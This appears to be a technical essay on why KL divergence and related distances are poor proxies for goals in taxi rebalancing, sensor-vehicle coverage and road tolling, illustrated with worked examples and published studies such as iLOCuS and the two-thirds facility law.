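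Switching to KL(Q||P) helps only if the designer optimises it. Huang and Peng (2018), in *Efficient Mobility-on-Demand System with Ride-Sharing*, simulate a centrally controlled fleet in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and use KL divergence to compare the distributions of demand and free seats, with demand as the first argument. In theory, the divergence becomes infinite if any origin–destination pair with demand has no free seat. But the logarithm makes the optimisation hard, so they replace the divergence with a linear approximation. This gives a vehicle with s free seats a credit of q log s, where q is the demand share of the pair it serves.

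Under this approximation, a pair without any vehicles contributes zero instead of an infinite penalty, and the fifth vehicle on a busy pair counts as much as the first. Other terms in the objective can still send vehicles to neglected riders, but the approximate divergence no longer does.

Choosing a different direction for the KL divergence also can't make up for a concentrated target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether a trained model covers many good answers depends on the target distribution as well as the type of divergence. If Q puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a P that matches it will too.

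### Distance between zones

Neither direction of KL accounts for where zones are relative to one another. Consider ten zones in a row, with centres 1 km apart and 10% of demand in each. The taxis start evenly spread, then 5% of the fleet moves from zone 1 to zone 2. Zone 1 now has half its target share, zone 2 has one and a half times its share, and KL(P||Q) is 0.026.

If the same taxis had gone to zone 10, the divergence would also be 0.026. The change would matter a lot to a rider in zone 1, because the missing taxis would be at the other end of the city instead of about a kilometre away.

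The Wasserstein distance does depend on how far the taxis are misplaced. It is the least average distance that taxis must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 5% of the fleet back 1 km from zone 2 gives an average of 0.05 km over the whole fleet. Moving the same share back 9 km from zone 10 gives an average of 0.45 km.

The problem gets smaller as KL approaches zero. No taxi has to travel further than the width of the city, so the Wasserstein distance is at most that width times the total variation distance, which Pinsker's inequality bounds in terms of KL. In the ten-zone city, a KL of 0.026 only guarantees a Wasserstein distance of at most about 1 km, which isn't very informative. A KL of 0.0002 guarantees at most 0.09 km, but few incentive schemes are likely to get that close to the target.

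The score also depends on how the designer draws the zones. Suppose that, under the scheme that abandons zone 4 in the four-zone city, the platform merges zones 3 and 4 into one "outer" zone with 22% of the taxis and 30% of the demand. The divergence drops from 0.105 to 0.015, although no taxi has moved. Merging zones can lower KL but never raise it, so a designer can improve the score by using a coarser map.

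Huang and Peng group locations into zones by travel time on the road network, using speeds and numbers of lanes, so places on opposite banks of a river need not share a zone just because they are close on a map. This makes each zone more meaningful, but KL divergence still treats all pairs of different zones alike.

The Wasserstein distance also depends on how the map is divided into zones. *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025), for example, compares supply with demand using straight-line distances between zone centres, so a taxi and a rider at opposite ends of one zone count as zero distance apart.

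### The same shares with fewer taxis

KL divergence doesn't measure the size of the fleet. A hundred taxis divided 40, 30, 20 and 10 match the target exactly, and so do ten taxis divided 4, 3, 2 and 1. KL is zero in both cases, but if a hundred people want a ride, a city with only ten taxis has a serious shortage.

This means the score can improve without helping anyone. The four-zone city starts with 55, 30, 10 and 5 taxis. Suppose the platform charges tolls in the two inner zones, and in response 35 drivers in zone 1 and 15 in zone 2 go home. That leaves 20, 15, 10 and 5 taxis, which match the target shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The divergence falls from 0.071 to zero, but riders in the centre have far fewer taxis and riders in zones 3 and 4 have no more than before.

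Mguni and colleagues avoid this in their experiment because the number of agents is fixed. Freelance drivers can log off, so a real platform would have to check how many do. The tolls in this example would also make money for the platform, so adding a cost term to the objective would make the scheme look even better.

In *Graph-Based Equilibrium Metrics*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2021), most of them at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, describe a "false balance" that comes from dividing the numbers of taxis and requests by their totals before comparing them. They make the same criticism of KL and other measures that add up differences zone by zone, and they also criticize these measures for ignoring geography.

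KL divergence ignores total coverage, but for some aims we can calculate how much that total matters. In *Exploring the sensing power of mixed vehicle fleets*, Han, Ji and colleagues (2024) study taxis, buses and dedicated vehicles that carry air-quality sensors around a district of Chengdu. They assume that each additional vehicle passing through a place adds less to the value of its data, and set that value proportional to N^0.2, where N is the number of vehicles. Doubling the coverage everywhere therefore raises the total value by 15%, but leaves KL divergence unchanged because it compares only each place's actual and target shares of the coverage.

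Han and colleagues maximise the total value and calculate the divergence only afterwards, as a second measure of performance. This seems sensible because a low KL means that the vehicles are in the right proportions, while the total value also reflects how much data they collect.

### Costs, empty driving and who gets a ride

KL also ignores everything about the taxis except their zones. Suppose the four-zone city matches its target all evening, but every hour ten drivers go from zone 1 to zone 4 and ten others go the opposite way, all without passengers. If each trip is 8 km, they drive 160 unnecessary km an hour, but KL stays at zero because each zone's share of taxis doesn't change.

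KL divergence also doesn't measure the burden on drivers. A platform could reach the target by paying drivers for their extra fuel and time, or by using tolls that leave many of them worse off, and the divergence would be the same.

It also matters which taxis are where. If five of the 100 taxis can carry a wheelchair and all five are in the centre, a wheelchair user at the edge has no service even if ten taxis are parked nearby. A rider there who wants a short trip also has no service if the nearby drivers turn down short trips. A designer could extend the distribution to cover vehicle types, but would also have to add every other feature that riders care about.

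Some designs use KL as one term in a larger objective and rely on the other terms to cover what it ignores. Huang and Peng's objective includes each customer's wait before pickup, the delay after it, and a fixed penalty for every customer who gets no ride. They add the divergence to prepare the fleet for future requests. A platform that minimised only the divergence would have no reason to pick up the people already waiting.

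*CRAWLING* (Garrabé and Russo, 2022) does something similar for individual cars looking for parking. Its system minimises the divergence between a car's route and the passengers' preferred behaviour, minus a reward for road conditions. The preferred behaviour is what the passengers would choose without disruptions, so it contains no information about roadworks or blocked streets. A car that followed it perfectly would have zero divergence even while driving towards a blocked street. The reward term supplies the missing information and also favours roads next to free parking spaces.

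### The same cases under other measures

Some of these problems go away with a different distance measure. Besides total variation and the Wasserstein distance, a common alternative is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, take the midpoint M = (P + Q)/2 and average the divergences from each distribution to M:

JS = ½ KL(P||M) + ½ KL(Q||M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and is at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The table gives all the measures for the examples, with the centres of the four zones also in a row, each 1 km from the next.

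| Case | KL(P\|\|Q) | KL(Q\|\|P) | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four zones, edge abandoned | 0.105 | infinite | 0.036 | 0.10 | 0.22 km |
| Four zones, P = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.122 | 0.127 | 0.031 | 0.20 | 0.50 km |
| Ten zones, 5% moved to the next zone | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.05 km |
| Ten zones, 5% moved to the far end | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.45 km |
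| Ten taxis or 100, both in target shares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 km |

The Wasserstein distance is the only measure that separates the two ten-zone cases, but it rates the scheme that abandons the edge more favourably than KL(P||Q) does. The second scheme, which serves everyone, misplaces more taxis and by longer distances, so its Wasserstein distance is more than twice as large. Total variation ranks the two schemes the same way. Only KL(Q||P) and Jensen–Shannon favour the second scheme, and the Jensen–Shannon difference is so small that slightly different numbers could reverse it.

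All of the measures compare shares, so they can't distinguish ten taxis from a hundred. The ordinary Wasserstein distance is undefined for unequal totals, because moving ten taxis can't turn them into a hundred. *Dynamic Models of Wasserstein-1-Type Unbalanced Transport* (2017) studies variants that allow unequal totals by adding a penalty for the difference.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much these differences matter in practice. They used a month of 2018 DiDi data from a large city, divided into 800 hexagons, and tried to predict the order answer rate, the proportion of requests that drivers accept. This rate is much closer to a platform's real aim than any distance between distributions. They didn't test KL, but they included the Hellinger distance, which also compares shares zone by zone, using the differences between their square roots.

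For predictions of the next ten minutes, the typical error in the logarithm of the answer rate was 0.136 with the Hellinger distance and 0.127 with the Wasserstein distance, so taking geography into account, as Wasserstein does, helped only a little. Comparing raw counts in each hexagon, which includes the totals but not the geography, did slightly worse than both, at 0.150. The team's own measure, which uses raw counts and also allows taxis to serve neighbouring hexagons, had an error of 0.055. Its lead was smaller for predictions an hour ahead, at 0.113 against 0.141 for Wasserstein.

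Some of the improvement probably comes just from distinguishing shortages from surpluses, so the comparison isn't quite a fair test of whether a good proxy needs both totals and geography. For their own measure, Zhou and colleagues gave the prediction model the ratio of requests to taxis, after allowing for movement between hexagons. This ratio shows whether there are too few taxis or too many. A distance is the same size for a shortage as for an equally large surplus, even though only the shortage leaves requests unanswered.

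## When the target distribution is itself the wrong goal

A better distance measure helps only if the target is worth reaching. For a fixed fleet size, all the measures in the previous section are lowest when every zone has exactly its target share, so the designer cannot use any of them to detect a wrong target.

The usual target, which sounds fair and efficient, gives every zone the same number of free cars per request. Riders notice how long a car takes to arrive rather than this ratio, and that wait depends mostly on how far away the nearest free car is.

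### The two-thirds law

Suppose n free cars stand at random points in a zone of area a. If n quadruples, the nearest car is on average half as far from a rider, because the distance falls with the square root of the density of cars. It equals c√(a/n), where c is a constant. If zone i has a share q_i of demand, the average pickup distance over all riders is

D = c Σ q_i √(a_i/n_i).

The designer has a fixed number of free cars and wants D to be as small as possible. One more car in zone i lowers D by about

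½ c q_i √a_i / n_i^(3/2).

If this saving were larger in one zone than in another, moving a car there would shorten the average pickup. At the best allocation the saving must therefore be the same in every zone, which gives

n_i ∝ q_i^(2/3) a_i^(1/3).

For zones of equal size, the number of cars should grow as demand to the power 2/3. A zone with eight times the demand of another should get only four times as many cars.

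In a city with 51 zones of equal size, the centre might have half the demand and each of the other fifty zones 1%. With 1,000 free cars, matching demand puts 500 in the centre and 10 in each outer zone, and the KL divergence is zero. The two-thirds law puts about 213 in the centre and nearly 16 in each outer zone. If every zone covers 4 km², this lengthens the average pickup distance in the centre from about 45 m to 68 m but shortens it elsewhere from 316 m to 252 m. The average across all riders is 12.6% longer when cars match demand than under the two-thirds law. The better allocation has a KL(P||Q) of about 0.175, so a designer who minimises the divergence would pay drivers to move away from that allocation.

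The same thing can happen in the four-zone city. Zone 1 is the dense centre and zone 4 is the sprawling edge, so suppose each zone covers twice the area of the one before.

| Allocation | Free cars in zones 1 to 4 | KL(P\|\|Q) | Average pickup distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonuses | 55, 30, 10, 5 | 0.071 | 28% above the minimum |
| Matched to demand | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0 | 6% above the minimum |
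| Two-thirds law | 26, 27, 26, 21 | 0.084 | the minimum |

The allocation with the shortest pickups scores worse on KL divergence than paying no bonuses, but matching demand still achieves about three-quarters of the possible reduction in pickup distance. If the four zones were the same size, matching demand would bring pickup distance within 1% of the minimum. The choice between the two targets matters most in cities where demand per square kilometre varies a lot.

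The power law relating facility density to population density comes from *Optimal design of spatial distribution networks*, in which Gastner and Newman look for the locations of hospitals, post offices and schools that minimise people's average distance to the nearest facility. Their derivation assumes that the areas served by different facilities have roughly the same shape and that their size varies smoothly across the country. To check these approximations, they had a computer place 5,000 facilities in the lower 48 US states, using census data for more than 8 million blocks. The density of facilities grew as population density to the power 0.663. Placing facilities in proportion to population does worse because it crowds them together in cities, where the second-nearest facility is hardly further away than the nearest.

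Proportional placement solves a different problem from the one the platform in this example had, which was to keep waits short. *Scaling laws between population and facility densities* (Um, Son and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes public services, which should be close to people, from businesses that want as many customers as possible. *Deconstructing laws of accessibility and facility distribution in cities* (Xu, Olmos and colleagues, 2020) summarises the results. The best density for businesses grows almost in direct proportion to population, and data from the United States and South Korea fit the patterns predicted for both kinds of facility. A proportional target for taxis similarly gives every driver about the same number of requests, which may be a good way to equalise drivers' earnings.

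Some dispatch systems aim for proportional supply explicitly. Miao, Han and colleagues (2016), in *Data-Driven Robust Taxi Dispatch under Demand Uncertainties*, try to give every region of New York the same ratio of demand to vacant taxis, partly because a queueing model links balanced supply to short waits. This objective is hard to optimise, so they minimise a substitute, the sum over regions of

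demand / (number of vacant taxis)^α.

When the savings are equal across regions, as above, the number of taxis grows as demand to the power 1/(1 + α). Miao and colleagues chose α = 0.1, which gives a power of 0.91, to stay close to the proxy, proportional supply. With α = 1/2, their substitute would have been close to the real aim, because for regions of equal size it would have matched the average pickup distance, apart from a constant. The solution would then have been the two-thirds law.

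The same exponent also appears in fleet sizing. A standard rule for call centres is to have enough staff for the expected workload, plus a reserve that grows with the square root of that workload. *Spatial Capacity Planning* shows that this reserve is too small for ride-hailing, because drivers also spend time getting to riders. To balance short waits against idle cars, the reserve should grow as the workload to the power 2/3. The number of busy cars still grows in proportion to the workload, so the two-thirds law applies only to free cars.

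### When the two-thirds law fails

The exponent depends on geography and on what the designer minimises. Gastner (2011) shows in *Scaling and entropy in p-median facility location along a line* that it is 1/2 if the population lives along a single road. *Some results on a class of functional optimization problems* (2018) gives the exponent in N dimensions as N/(N + 1) for average distance and N/(N + 2) for average squared distance. A designer might prefer squared distance because a twenty-minute wait is more than twice as bad as a ten-minute one. In a two-dimensional city the exponent would then be 1/2, which would move even more cars to the outskirts.

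Allocating cars by a single power of demand may not suit the whole city. *Spatiotemporal Pricing and Fleet Management of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Networks* (Lai and Li, 2022) models a Manhattan fleet whose pickup time falls as a different power of the number of idle cars in each zone. If an extra car shortens pickups more in a zone with an open street grid than in one with one-way streets and bridges, no single power of demand gives the best allocation.

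Xu and colleagues tested the law inside cities, using distances along roads. They took ten types of facility, such as hospitals and bars, in six American and Gulf cities and calculated the best locations for each. The exponent was close to 2/3 only when facilities occupied no more than about 10% to 20% of the populated blocks. Locations chosen to minimise straight-line distance did about as well as the actual ones, and much worse than locations chosen using the road network. Existing facilities are a poor guide to the right exponent. Xu and colleagues found no consistent law in the actual locations, and *Multi-scaling mix and non-universality between population and facility density* (2012) reports that in China the exponent for a given type of facility rises with local income.

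A taxi also differs from a hospital in that it can serve only one party at a time, so the nearest car may already be on its way to someone else. *Dynamic Spatial Matching* (Kanoria, 2021) studies how much this lengthens pickups when riders and cars appear at random places. If a two-dimensional city has exactly as many cars as riders and matches them all at once, the average pickup distance exceeds the distance to the nearest car by a factor that grows very slowly, as √(log N) for N riders. If riders and cars arrive over time and the city always has m free cars, a good matching rule keeps the average pickup distance proportional to 1/√m. The square-root assumption therefore remains a good approximation.

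The law does worse when cars are scarce. It takes the number of free cars as given, but a driver on a long pickup isn't free. Ghili and Kumar include this in their model. In a zone with λ requests an hour and n drivers, each driver waits n/λ hours for a request and then drives t/n hours to the rider, where t reflects the size of the zone. The number of rides an hour is therefore

n / (n/λ + t/n) = λn² / (n² + tλ).

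Suppose two zones both have t = 1, and one gets 40 requests an hour and the other 10. With 50 drivers, a proportional split of 40 and 10 produces 48.1 rides an hour, while the split of 36 and 14 that the two-thirds law recommends produces 48.3. With ten drivers, a proportional split of eight and two produces 27.5 rides an hour. Moving one driver from the busy zone to the quiet one lowers this to 26.8, and putting all ten in the busy zone raises it to 28.6.

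A platform that wants as many rides as possible should therefore give the quiet zone more than its share of cars on an evening with plenty of cars, and none when cars are very scarce. A platform that also cares about fair access would refuse to leave the zone without cars, but no fixed set of shares is best for both situations.

This also clarifies Ghili and Kumar's result that the platform does best with some skew towards dense areas. The result concerns the fraction of requests that become rides. In the 36–14 split, the busy zone has fewer cars per request than the quiet one, but it still serves 97% of its requests, compared with 95% in the quiet zone.

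### Even flow on unequal roads

A traffic planner can make a similar mistake by aiming for even flow. Mguni and colleagues chose tolls to even out traffic in their London simulation, and the drivers' welfare rose too. But suppose two roads lead to the same place. The first always costs 2 in time and fuel, and the second costs x, the share of traffic on it. Even if every driver takes the second road, the cost to each is only 1, so nobody has a reason to use the first.

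Now the planner charges a toll of 1.5 on the second road. Half the drivers move to the first road, where the travel cost is 2. The others have a travel cost of 0.5 plus the toll, which also comes to 2, so nobody wants to switch. Flow is even, but the average travel cost has risen from 1 to (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25. Even if the planner refunded every toll, the average driver would be worse off by 0.25.

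Before the toll, the KL divergence from an even split is log 2, or about 0.69, the highest possible value for two roads. The toll reduces it to zero, a perfect score, but travel becomes 25% more expensive.

No other split would have been better than the original. If a share x of drivers uses the second road, the average cost is x² + 2(1 − x), which keeps falling until x reaches 1. To minimise total cost, a planner should compare how much one more driver adds to it on each road, including delays to everyone else. On the first road, the driver adds 2. On the second, the driver adds x for their own journey and another x in delays to others, which also totals 2 when everyone uses that road. An even split equalises these additions if the roads are identical, as the two outer routes were in the Braess network, but in general it does not.

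### Targets learned from completed trips

Even with the right formula for the target, a designer needs to know demand, which platforms often estimate from completed trips. Suppose two zones each have 100 requests in an hour, and the platform has 100 cars that can each serve one request. It sends 80 cars to zone 1 and 20 to zone 2. It then records 80 trips from zone 1 and 20 from zone 2, so it sets the next target at 80% and 20%. The cars already match that target, so the KL divergence is zero. Their divergence from the true demand of 50% and 50% is 0.19.

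More data of the same kind won't correct this, because the platform will record 80 and 20 again the next day. If it had started with 60 and 40, it would have learned a target of 60% and 40%. Total trips don't reveal the problem either, since the platform completes 100 an hour in every case. The split changes only riders' chances of getting a car, which here are 80% in zone 1 and 20% in zone 2.

Statisticians call such data censored. The 20 trips in zone 2 show only that at least 20 people wanted a ride. Bike-sharing records are censored in the same way, because an empty station records no departures however many people wanted a bike.

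Machine-learning researchers use "performative prediction" for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. A forecast is performatively stable if acting on it produces data that confirm it. In the two-zone city, every split of the 100 cars is stable, so the platform can't treat an accurate forecast of completed trips as evidence that it has measured demand.

Adding cars only partly helps. With 150 cars split 80/20, zone 1 has 120 cars for 100 requests, so the platform records 100 trips there and 30 in zone 2. The next target sets zone 2's share at 30/130, or 23%, which is about 35 cars. Its share keeps growing until it has 50 cars and zone 1 has 100. Every car then has a rider, so the recorded trips match the target, but half the requests in zone 2 remain unserved. Starting from an 80/20 split, the platform needs 200 cars, as many as there are requests, to reach equal shares.

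A more sophisticated forecast doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Miao and colleagues use taxi operating records to build a set of plausible demands, and their dispatch system prepares for the worst case in the set. This protects riders against errors caused by ordinary day-to-day variation. But if a neighbourhood has been short of taxis throughout the period, all of its records understate demand, and so does the set built from them.

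Ride-hailing platforms can also record requests that nobody served. In the two-zone example, this would reveal the true demand immediately if riders who didn't get a car kept requesting one. Suppose instead that half of them don't open the app the next day. Zone 1 then has 90 requests and zone 2 has 60, so the new target is 60% and 40%. This is much better than 80% and 20%, but zone 2's share is still too low. Lai and Li model such a response by making requests fall exponentially as pickups take longer or fares rise, so demand in a zone depends partly on how many cars the platform sends there.

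Ghili and Kumar's method for New York compares departures with arrivals and can detect a shortage even after riders have stopped searching for cars. It shows where a platform serves a smaller fraction of potential riders, but it doesn't estimate how many rides are missing, so a designer can't turn it directly into a target. Ghili and Kumar note that other economists infer unseen demand from the number of available cars and completed trips, using a formula for how often riders and drivers find each other. This gives a numerical estimate, but its accuracy depends on the formula being right.

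A platform can also experiment by sending extra cars to zone 2 for a few weeks. If they all find riders, demand was higher than the records showed. The extra cars may have to stay for some time, because people who have given up on the service need to find out that it has improved. (Drivers can also distort measured demand deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

### Targets derived from a stated aim

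None of this means that target distributions are always a mistake. In their work on air-quality sensors, Han and colleagues derive the target from their formula for the value of the data. In its general form, N visits to a place of importance w are worth wN^β, with β between 0 and 1. The planner has a fixed total number of visits. At the best allocation, one more visit must add the same value everywhere, which gives

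N ∝ w^(1/(1−β)).

A planner who could send vehicles anywhere would maximise the value of the data by matching this distribution exactly.

The same calculation gives the two-thirds law. Average pickup distance is a sum of terms proportional to wN^(−1/2), where w is now demand, and putting β = −1/2 into the formula gives a power of 2/3. For air quality, where β is 0.2, the power is 1.25. Important places should therefore get more than a proportional share of sensor visits, while busy zones should get less than a proportional share of taxis. The target depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra vehicle declines, as well as on importance or demand.

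A proportional target is exactly right in between, when the benefit to riders grows with the logarithm of the number of cars in their zone. Going from one car to two is then worth as much as going from 50 to 100. If the fleet size is fixed, the designer wants to maximise Σ Q log P, and the shortfall from the best possible value is

Σ Q log Q − Σ Q log P = KL(Q||P).

For this aim, the divergence measures exactly how much benefit the riders have lost, so it isn't a proxy. This holds only for KL(Q||P), not for KL(P||Q).

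A planner who already has a target can make it look better justified than it is by working backwards to a formula that supports it. Han and colleagues prove that this is always possible, because for any target distribution a planner can choose importance weights that make the target maximise the value formula. They chose their own β partly by working backwards. They decided that the most important square kilometre should get three times as many vehicles as the least important, then calculated the β that would produce this ratio. Their importance weights have a firmer basis, since they come from population density and the locations of emission sources such as factories and traffic.

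The target also stays the same for every budget only because the value formula is a power of N. Suppose instead that two places have importance 3 and 1, and that N visits to a place are worth its importance times log(1 + N). With two visits available, the planner should send both to the more important place, but with ten, it should send eight there and two to the other. A designer who values visits this way needs to recalculate the target whenever the budget changes.

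Even when the target is well derived, KL divergence from it is not a reliable measure of the planner's aim. Han and colleagues derive their target as if the planner could send vehicles anywhere, but buses keep to their routes and taxis go where their passengers want. When they compared fleets that produced data of equal total value, the fleets with more types of vehicle always had lower divergence. They also found that a mixed fleet could come close to the target on a small budget while producing data of low total value.

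A designer who can write down the aim may not need a target distribution. Xu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching*, set bonuses for each zone by predicting how drivers will respond, which riders they will then serve, and how much profit will remain after the bonuses are paid. In simulations based on New York data, this earned 2.4% to 8.4% more than the best alternative they tested. Two zones with the same shortage of drivers can need different bonuses, because an extra driver may make a valuable trip possible in only one of them. Extra drivers can also be worth paying for when every request already has a car, if they allow better matches. Profit is still a proxy for what riders want, but unlike a target distribution, it depends on the trips drivers make.

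## When the budget runs out before the target is reached

If the target is right and the budget is large enough to reach it, the choice of distance measure hardly matters, because every distance is zero at a perfect match. Most budgets run out earlier, so the designer has to choose among imperfect matches, and different measures rank these differently.

A designer who gives any weight to the cost of payments will normally stop short of the target. KL divergence is almost flat near a perfect match, so rerouting the last few cars improves the score very little but costs at least as much per car as rerouting the others. In simulations of ride-hailing cars, *Optimal Drive-by Sensing in Urban Road Networks with Large-scale Ridesourcing Vehicles* (2022) found that small gains in coverage cost up to 13 cents a trip, but larger gains required steeply rising payments because the detours got longer.

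### How cost reduces a zone's share

Suppose each car in zone i costs the platform c_i dollars an hour, and the platform minimises

KL(P||Q) + λ Σ c_i P_i,

where λ is again the number of nats that a dollar is worth. (With a fixed budget, λ is whatever value makes the spending fit.) Moving a small share of the fleet from zone j to zone i changes this total at the rate

log(P_i/Q_i) + λc_i − log(P_j/Q_j) − λc_j.

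At the best allocation no such move helps, so log(P_i/Q_i) + λc_i must be the same in every zone. This gives

P_i ∝ Q_i exp(−λc_i).

Each extra dollar of cost therefore multiplies a zone's share by the same factor, before the shares are rescaled to add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula for training language models, with a reward in place of the negative cost.

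If the platform uses KL(Q||P) instead, the same reasoning gives

P_i = Q_i/(μ + λc_i),

where μ is the number that makes the shares add up to one. An expensive zone now loses cars roughly in proportion to its cost, which is much milder than an exponential loss.

In the four-zone city, suppose that only zone 4 is costly, that its target share is 10%, and that exp(−λc) = 0.1. Minimising KL(P||Q) plus the cost term reduces zone 4's share to 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. Using KL(Q||P) instead reduces it to 3.1%. If the cost doubles, the shares fall to 0.11% and 1.8%.

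Under the milder formula, costly zones still lose almost all of their share as λ grows. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), another paper on language models, derives both the formula and a bound on this share. In the taxi example, if one zone is cheapest, the combined share of all the others is at most their combined target share divided by the product of λ and the smallest cost difference.

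The comparison between 1.1% and 3.1% also overstates the advantage of KL(Q||P), because it holds λ fixed rather than spending. A platform with 3.1% of its cars in zone 4 pays for almost three times as many cars there as one with 1.1%. If zone 4 is the only costly zone and the budget is fixed, both directions of the divergence put the same number of cars in it. The direction matters when the designer must divide a budget between zones with different costs.

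### Four ways to spend $100

Suppose drivers work in zones 1 and 2 without extra pay, but want an extra $5 an hour to work in zone 3 and $20 to work in zone 4. For 100 cars, the target puts 20 in zone 3 and 10 in zone 4. Reaching it would cost 20 × $5 + 10 × $20 = $300 an hour, but the platform has only $100.

The table shows the best use of this money under three measures of distance and under average pickup distance, which uses the same formula and zone areas as the previous section. The numbers of cars are averages over the hour, so they may not be whole numbers.

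| What the platform minimises | Free cars in zones 1 to 4 | KL(P\|\|Q) | KL(Q\|\|P) | Total variation | Average pickup distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P\|\|Q) | 48.2, 36.2, 14.2, 1.5 | 0.081 | 0.131 | 0.144 | 10% above the minimum |
| KL(Q\|\|P) | 49.4, 37.1, 11.3, 2.2 | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.165 | 2% above the minimum |
| Total variation | 45.7, 34.3, 20.0, 0 | 0.107 | infinite | 0.100 | no cars at the edge |
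| Average pickup distance | 43.4, 45.1, 8.6, 2.8 | 0.111 | 0.139 | 0.185 | the minimum |

Total variation measures only how many cars are misplaced, so the cheapest way to lower it is to fill zone 3 and spend nothing on zone 4. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far cars are misplaced, but minimising it still leaves zone 4 empty if the zone centres are in a row, 1 km apart. A car in zone 4 then reduces the distance by twice as much as one in zone 3 but costs four times as much.

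KL(P||Q) keeps one or two cars at the edge, about half as many as would be best for riders. It also ranks the best allocation for riders last of the four, behind the one that abandons zone 4. The target causes part of the problem, but the budget makes it worse, since matching demand exactly would leave pickups only 6% longer than the minimum for 100 cars.

Riders at the edge should lose some cars in any case, because the money for one car there pays for four in zone 3. How many they should lose depends on how waits respond to extra cars. Under the pickup formula, the number of cars in a zone is proportional to

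(q_i √a_i / (μ + λc_i))^(2/3),

so even when cost dominates, doubling it removes only about 37% of the cars. The exponential loss under KL(P||Q) comes from the logarithm in its definition and has nothing to do with how long anyone waits.

### Paying taxis to measure air pollution

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) designed *iLOCuS*, a payment scheme with a fixed budget, and tested it on real taxi data. The taxis carry air-quality sensors and take readings wherever they go. Drivers look for passengers in busy districts, so the rest of the city gets few readings. An organisation that wants the data supplies a budget and a target distribution over places and times, and the system pays some of the taxis without passengers to follow routes that bring the readings closer to the target. It aims to minimise KL(P||O), where P is the distribution of the readings and O is the target. When the target is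 uniform, this is the same as maximising the entropy of the readings, an older measure of how evenly they are spread.

A driver receives up to $20 for ten minutes' work. The system pays less if the assigned route ends somewhere with a better chance of finding a passenger, because that chance is worth money to the driver. In the experiments, this discount is $2 times the increase in the probability of finding a passenger, so it can't exceed $2, and each taxi costs between $18 and $20. A budget of $1,000 therefore pays for 50 to 55 taxis.

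Finding the best set of taxis and routes is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The algorithm instead improves a plan step by step:

1. It picks taxis and routes at random until it has spent the budget.
2. It finds the place and time with the highest ratio P/O, where readings are most excessive.
3. Among the taxis passing through, it looks for the affordable change of route that would lower the divergence most, using the slope of KL to estimate the effect.
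4. It makes that change and repeats the search, usually settling after 20 to 60 rounds.

Xu, Chen and colleagues used data from 20,067 Beijing taxis in November 2015. They divided a 15 km by 15 km area into 225 square cells and simulated 500 taxis in ten-minute periods at five times of day, with a budget of $1,000 per period. Between 100 and 250 of the taxis already had passengers, so the system couldn't redirect them. A taxi could move at most one cell every two minutes.

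The tests used four targets. The first was uniform, which suits general monitoring of a city. The second had a single peak, for example around a factory district, the third had two peaks, and the fourth had a peak that moved during the period. Without payments, the divergence from the uniform target was between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on the time of day. For the other three targets, it was between 1.1 and 2.8.

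### What a 27% improvement means

The abstract says that the system reduces dissimilarity by up to 26.99%. This is the average over the five times of day for the uniform target, compared with paying nobody. But the percentage isn't the fall from the original divergence. Xu, Chen and colleagues calculate

(KL without payments − KL with payments) / KL with payments,

so they divide by the improved value. A system that lowered KL from 0.6 to 0.3 would score 100% on this measure, although half the mismatch remained. Dividing by the original value gives smaller numbers:

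| Target | Reported improvement | Fall from the original KL |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 27.0% | 20.8% |
| One peak | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Two peaks | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Moving peak | 14.9% | 12.9% |

The algorithm lowered KL by 21%, about three times the reduction of about 7% from spending the same budget on randomly chosen taxis and routes. But about four-fifths of the mismatch remained, leaving KL between 0.3 and 0.55 for the uniform target. KL would be 0.3 if 26% of the cells had no readings and the others had equal shares. The organisation can't tell from the remaining divergence whether its map has empty cells like these or just too many readings in the centre.

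A larger budget reduced the mismatch, up to a point. With $8,000 per period and the uniform target, the reported improvement was about 154%, which means the mismatch fell by about 61%. At $20 each, this budget could pay for 400 taxis, at least as many as were free. The remaining mismatch is therefore probably due to taxis with passengers, the distance a taxi can cover in ten minutes, and the imperfect search, which more money could do little to change.

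*Coverage-Aware Routing with Approximate Equilibrium Guarantees for Location-Diversity Vehicular Crowdsensing* (Jaimes and Dina, 2026) calculates a penalty for poor coverage by adding up the squared distance from each part of the map to the nearest sensing vehicle's route. An earlier version of the work used the inverse of this penalty as its measure of coverage. The paper now reports reductions in the penalty itself, because the percentage reduction in the penalty differs from the percentage increase in its inverse.

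They also show how much the baseline matters. In one test on the Monaco road network, a simple routing method achieved 99.97% of the best possible gain, if the comparison was with a map from which the rerouted vehicles were missing. Compared with those vehicles' usual routes, it achieved 10.2%. (The best possible improvement over the usual routes was itself only 0.33%, so little was at stake.)

### A rival method that made the match worse

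Xu, Chen and colleagues also tested Greedy-SC, an existing method that chooses vehicles to cover as many cells as possible over time. For all four targets, it left the readings further from the target than paying nobody did.

This doesn't show that Greedy-SC is bad at collecting data, because a plan can cover more cells than another and still have a higher KL. Suppose 16 taxis serve ten cells and the target is uniform. One plan puts seven taxis in the centre and one in each of the other nine cells, which covers the whole map and gives a KL of 0.38. Another puts two taxis in each of eight cells and leaves two cells empty, for a KL of 0.22. A designer who wants to cover as many cells as possible would choose the first plan despite its higher KL.

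Of these two proxies, Greedy-SC optimises the number of cells covered and iLOCuS optimises KL divergence, so comparing the methods by KL divergence alone favours iLOCuS. If Greedy-SC did cover more cells than iLOCuS, the two proxies rank the methods in opposite order.

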